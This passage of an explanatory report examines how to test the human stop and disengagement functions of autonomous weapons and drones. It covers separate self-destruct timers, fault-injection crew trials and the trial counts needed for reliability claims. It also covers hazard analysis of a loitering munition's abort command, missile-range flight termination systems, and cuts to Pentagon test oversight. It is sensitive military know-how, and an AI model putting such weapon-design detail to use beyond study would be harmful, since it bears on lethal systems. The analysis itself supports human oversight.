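The M85's record suggests keeping the timer separate from the system it must stop. If the timer runs on the same computer that flies the drone and picks its targets, a software crash could disable the timer along with the computer. A small separate circuit that cuts power to the fuze would still work. Drones have room for one and don't have to survive being fired from a gun, so their devices may well be more reliable than a bomblet's, but there are no published field failure rates to confirm this.

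The Hague rule for drifting mines may suit drones better than a timer that starts at launch, because its time limit starts when control ends. An operator could then supervise a long flight, and the drone would have to become harmless soon after losing contact. An hour would be far too long, since a drone flying at 30 m/s covers 108 km in that time. To stay within the 3.6 km that the drifting mine travelled, the drone would have to become harmless within two minutes. A two-minute limit would still not protect people below if the drone lost its link 15 seconds before impact.

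## What testing can show about a stop function

Proving-ground tests of self-destructing mines poorly predicted how the mines performed in the field. A stop function that relies on a crew is even harder to test, because each trial occupies a team of trained people for hours.

### From fault to safe state

Pressing the button and checking that the weapon stops tests whether the command takes effect, which is only one of the four conditions for a working stop. If the button works 99.9% of the time but crews notice only 60% of faults soon enough to press it, the stop function as a whole works for about 60% of faults.

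A test of the whole function starts with a fault and ends when the weapon can no longer harm the wrong target. For an air-defence battery, testers could feed a false missile track into the computer three hours into a routine watch, without telling the crew. They would record when the first sign of trouble appeared on the screen, when someone questioned the track, when an officer gave an order and when the order took effect. The trial would succeed only if the order took effect before an interceptor would have hit a friendly aircraft. Testers would also need to run watches with realistic enemy missiles, because a crew that never fired would pass every fault trial. They would have to keep faults rare, because experiments suggest that operators miss more problems when problems are uncommon.

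Testers already have some of the methods needed to test a stop function. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a test interface for altering sensor readings and injecting software faults. It also describes "failure path testing", in which testers cause problems such as a lost network connection to see whether the system fails safely. The department cautions that reaction time and accuracy may be too crude to describe how people perform in a complex setting, and that injected faults may not reproduce real conditions.

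### How many trials it takes

Suppose a stop function works in every one of n trials. If its true reliability were only R, the chance of such a run would be Rⁿ. Testers can claim at least R with confidence C once that chance has fallen to 1 − C, which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) rounded up. The table also shows how many trials testers need if they decide beforehand to tolerate one failure.

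| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Ten crews could complete 299 trials in a month if each crew stood one watch a day with one planted fault in it. They would need about ten months for 2,995. An armed force could therefore test for 99%, at least for an important weapon, but would struggle to test for 99.9%.

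The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same crew are not independent. In the extreme case, if each crew either always catches the fault or always misses it, three hundred successes by ten crews would count as only ten trials, which support a reliability of just 74%. Recruiting more crews is therefore better than running more trials with the same ones, who will also start looking for planted faults.

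A larger problem is that testers choose which faults to test. Suppose that testers thought of the kinds of fault that make up 80% of those in service, and that crews stop the weapon in 99% of these cases but only half of the others. The stop then works in about 89% of all faults, but more trials of the faults testers thought of would still give a success rate of about 99%.

Operating records can help estimate how much the testers have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of faults seen. If a navy has recorded 40 faults and eight are the only examples of their kind, the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is about one in five. The estimate works only if crews report their faults, and the Gettysburg's crew did not report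 its IFF failures.

Software trained on examples makes unfamiliar faults more likely, because engineers cannot read its rules in the code. The guidebook describes a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but is responding to a shade of red. It would pass every test with an ordinary sign, but might also halt for a red shirt. Testers can use a program to search thousands of simulated situations for those where the system's behaviour changes abruptly, then recreate them in live trials. This can uncover faults nobody had imagined, if the simulation is realistic enough to contain them.

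### Analysing the whole control loop

Engineers can also look for unfamiliar faults on paper. In system-theoretic process analysis, which the guidebook lists among its methods, analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. They then work out how each command could become dangerous. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command that calls off a loitering munition's dive.

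| What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not give the command when needed | The video has frozen and the operator is looking at an old picture | Show the picture's age |
| The operator gives it when it is not needed | The operator mistakes a soldier for a civilian, and the target escapes | Let the munition circle and attack again |
| The operator gives it too late | The munition can no longer pull out of its dive | Mark the last usable moment on the screen |
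| The command stops applying too soon | The munition pulls up, finds the same target by itself and dives again | Block that target until the operator clears it |

A simple test of the command would miss the last of these hazards, because the munition does pull up when told to.

This analysis costs little compared with 299 trials and can be done before the weapon is built. But it gives no probabilities, and it depends on an accurate diagram. Analysts who assumed that every IFF reply reaches the part of the computer that controls launches would have missed the software fault that Eyer describes on the Gettysburg. The two methods work best together, with testers planting faults that the analysis identifies and measuring how often crews catch them.

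### Flight termination on missile ranges

Engineers take the stop function used on missile and rocket test ranges unusually seriously. A flight termination system ends the flight of a vehicle that goes astray, for example by breaking it up with an explosive charge or shutting down its engine. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common requirements for American ranges, including detailed tests for the system's receivers, batteries and charges.

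The best-known reliability figure is 99.9% at 95% confidence, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required for commercial launches. It applied separately to the equipment aboard the rocket and to the ground system that sends the command to destroy it. Proving the figure by testing alone would take 2,995 tests without a failure, so engineers predicted it with a statistical model that combined the reliability of the parts and allowed for wear from storage, transport and handling.

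Duplicate equipment makes such a prediction much easier to support. If 99 trials without a failure show that a destruct circuit is at least 97% reliable, two such circuits that fail independently reach 99.91%. That saves almost 2,900 trials, but only if no single fault can disable both circuits. The regulations therefore also required engineers to look for single points of failure. The detonator shared by the M85 bomblet's two fuzes is one example.

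These percentages leave out the chance that the safety officer decides wrongly or too late. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Support systems* (2012) required a flight safety system to include the equipment that helps its crew decide whether to end a flight. By that standard, IFF would be part of a warship's stop function, and each IFF failure would count against the ship's ability to stop a bad shot.

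Authority on a range is equally clear. Range safety staff control the termination system, and the launch team may not trigger it without their approval, so an engineer who has spent years on a missile does not have to decide whether to destroy it.

The officer's task is also easier than a weapon crew's. The launch time is known, and the dangerous part of the flight is usually short. The officer has to judge whether the rocket is leaving its permitted area and does not have to tell friend from enemy. Destroying a healthy rocket by mistake wastes money but does not leave a city undefended, and normally nobody is jamming the command.

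Armed forces generally leave flight termination systems off the missiles they deploy for war, although some interceptors have their own destruct function. The equipment adds weight and takes up space, a fault could destroy a working missile, and an enemy might find a way to trigger it. Some other test-range safeguards are easier to keep when a weapon is deployed.

| Feature on a test range | Whether a fielded weapon can keep it |
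|---|---|
| Separate receiver, battery and cut-off | Yes on larger missiles and many drones, but small munitions have little room |
| Independent tracking | Sometimes, through another unit's radar and a working data link |
| An officer whose main job is to stop the flight | At a command post, but not for every drone |
| A clear rule for when to stop | For leaving an area or exceeding a time limit, but not for a mistaken identity |
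| A full check shortly before flight | Partly, through built-in tests, though the weapon may have spent years in storage |
| Little harm from an unnecessary stop | Not when the weapon is the only defence against an attack |

The standard also covers onboard units that can end a vehicle's flight without a command from the ground. This is probably the most useful idea for a drone that may lose contact, since a separate unit could disarm it whenever it left its search area. The unit would need reliable navigation, and it could not distinguish a tank from a bus inside the area.

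### What the directive requires of testers

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, regardless of how the department buys it. The testing must include opponents who adapt and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".

After the initial operational tests, testers have to check that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features". They must also identify any new operating state, such as a new kind of standby. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. These transitions deserve attention because operators can misjudge their effects. In April 2003, the tactical director did not expect that moving a Patriot battery's launchers from standby to ready would let the battery fire by itself.

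Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram weapons that use AI, though the directive sets no time limit. Each new version weakens the evidence from earlier trials. If an army updated a weapon every two weeks and repeated 299 crew trials each time, it would run 7,774 trials a year.

Engineers can reduce the burden of retesting by isolating critical code from the rest, another method in the guidebook. If the stop function runs on separate hardware that an update does not touch, the evidence for that hardware remains valid. Evidence about the crew may still become outdated, since people may check an improved version less carefully.

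The directive's section on testing does not mention disengagement or deactivation by name. A strict tester would surely count both as critical safety features, but a programme could satisfy the wording by testing only the stop button.

### What is public about compliance

The department acknowledges in its guidebook that its five ethical principles for AI, including the governable principle, have "no clear and established standards for implementation, testing, or evaluation" in autonomous systems. In January 2023, more than two and a half years earlier, the directive had made senior officials responsible for writing testable requirements for those principles.

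The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office also decides how far the services must retest a weapon after a change. It had difficulties with AI even before its recent cuts. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reports the office's finding that testers lacked the right facilities, tools and expertise.

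In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade writes that surveys are "often the only means" of evaluating operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. A survey can show that a crew felt overloaded, but not whether the crew would have caught a false track.

No published evaluation seems to report how often crews stopped an autonomous weapon after testers planted a fault. The 2006 Patriot test comes closest, but Hawley's account of it gives no rate. Classified results may exist.

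In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had risen to 45 by January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) attributes a starting figure of 126 to the same audit. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

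The services run most of the tests themselves, so testing continues despite the cuts, but with less outside oversight. That oversight was already limited for weapons bought by faster routes. According to the letter, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on one such route in February 2026, and GAO had heard concerns that the services might be using these routes to avoid operational testing. The directive's testing requirements still apply to those weapons, but there may be nobody outside the service to notice if it neglects them.

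Outsiders also have less information now. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the department described this as a security measure. POGO found the files still online in August and published its own links to them.

### Whether testing costs more lives than it saves

The argument for fielding weapons faster is serious, because soldiers may die while a useful weapon is held back for testing. The guidebook describes a system that could save lives in an imminent operation but has already behaved unexpectedly several times and is untested in some of the conditions it will face. The guidebook does not settle what a commander should do in that situation.

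Hegseth has pushed for speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a November memo told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Recording the harm from waiting is reasonable, since accident investigators never count it. But an official who has to report every delay, but not the risk of going ahead, has a reason to approve a weapon with an untested stop function.

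Testers reply that weapons with hidden faults also kill soldiers. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do all the work the law requires, according to CBS News. But some former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025).

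Counting only deaths, extra testing is worthwhile if

s × d < a × t

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Lives the weapon would save each month |
| d | Months of delay for testing |
| a | Deaths each month from a fault that the tests would find and engineers would fix |
| t | Months the fault would otherwise remain in service |

In a hypothetical case, a counter-drone gun would save two lives a month, but testing delays it by three months, so six people die whom it would have saved. The tests reveal a fault that would have killed one person every four months. Testing saves 15 lives if the fault would have lasted through five years of service, but only one if engineers would have corrected it after the first death. In the second case, the delay was a mistake because it led to more deaths than testing prevented.

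The disagreement therefore depends partly on how quickly armed forces correct faults once a weapon is in use. The record is not encouraging, since errors like those of 2003 still appeared in Patriot's tests long afterwards. An urgent need can still justify fielding a weapon early, particularly one with a narrow task.

Armed forces can partly avoid choosing between fielding a weapon quickly and testing it fully by restricting how it is used while trials continue. A base under drone attack could receive an automated gun at once but use it only with an operator's approval for each shot. Commanders could allow automatic fire once enough crews had passed the fault trials.
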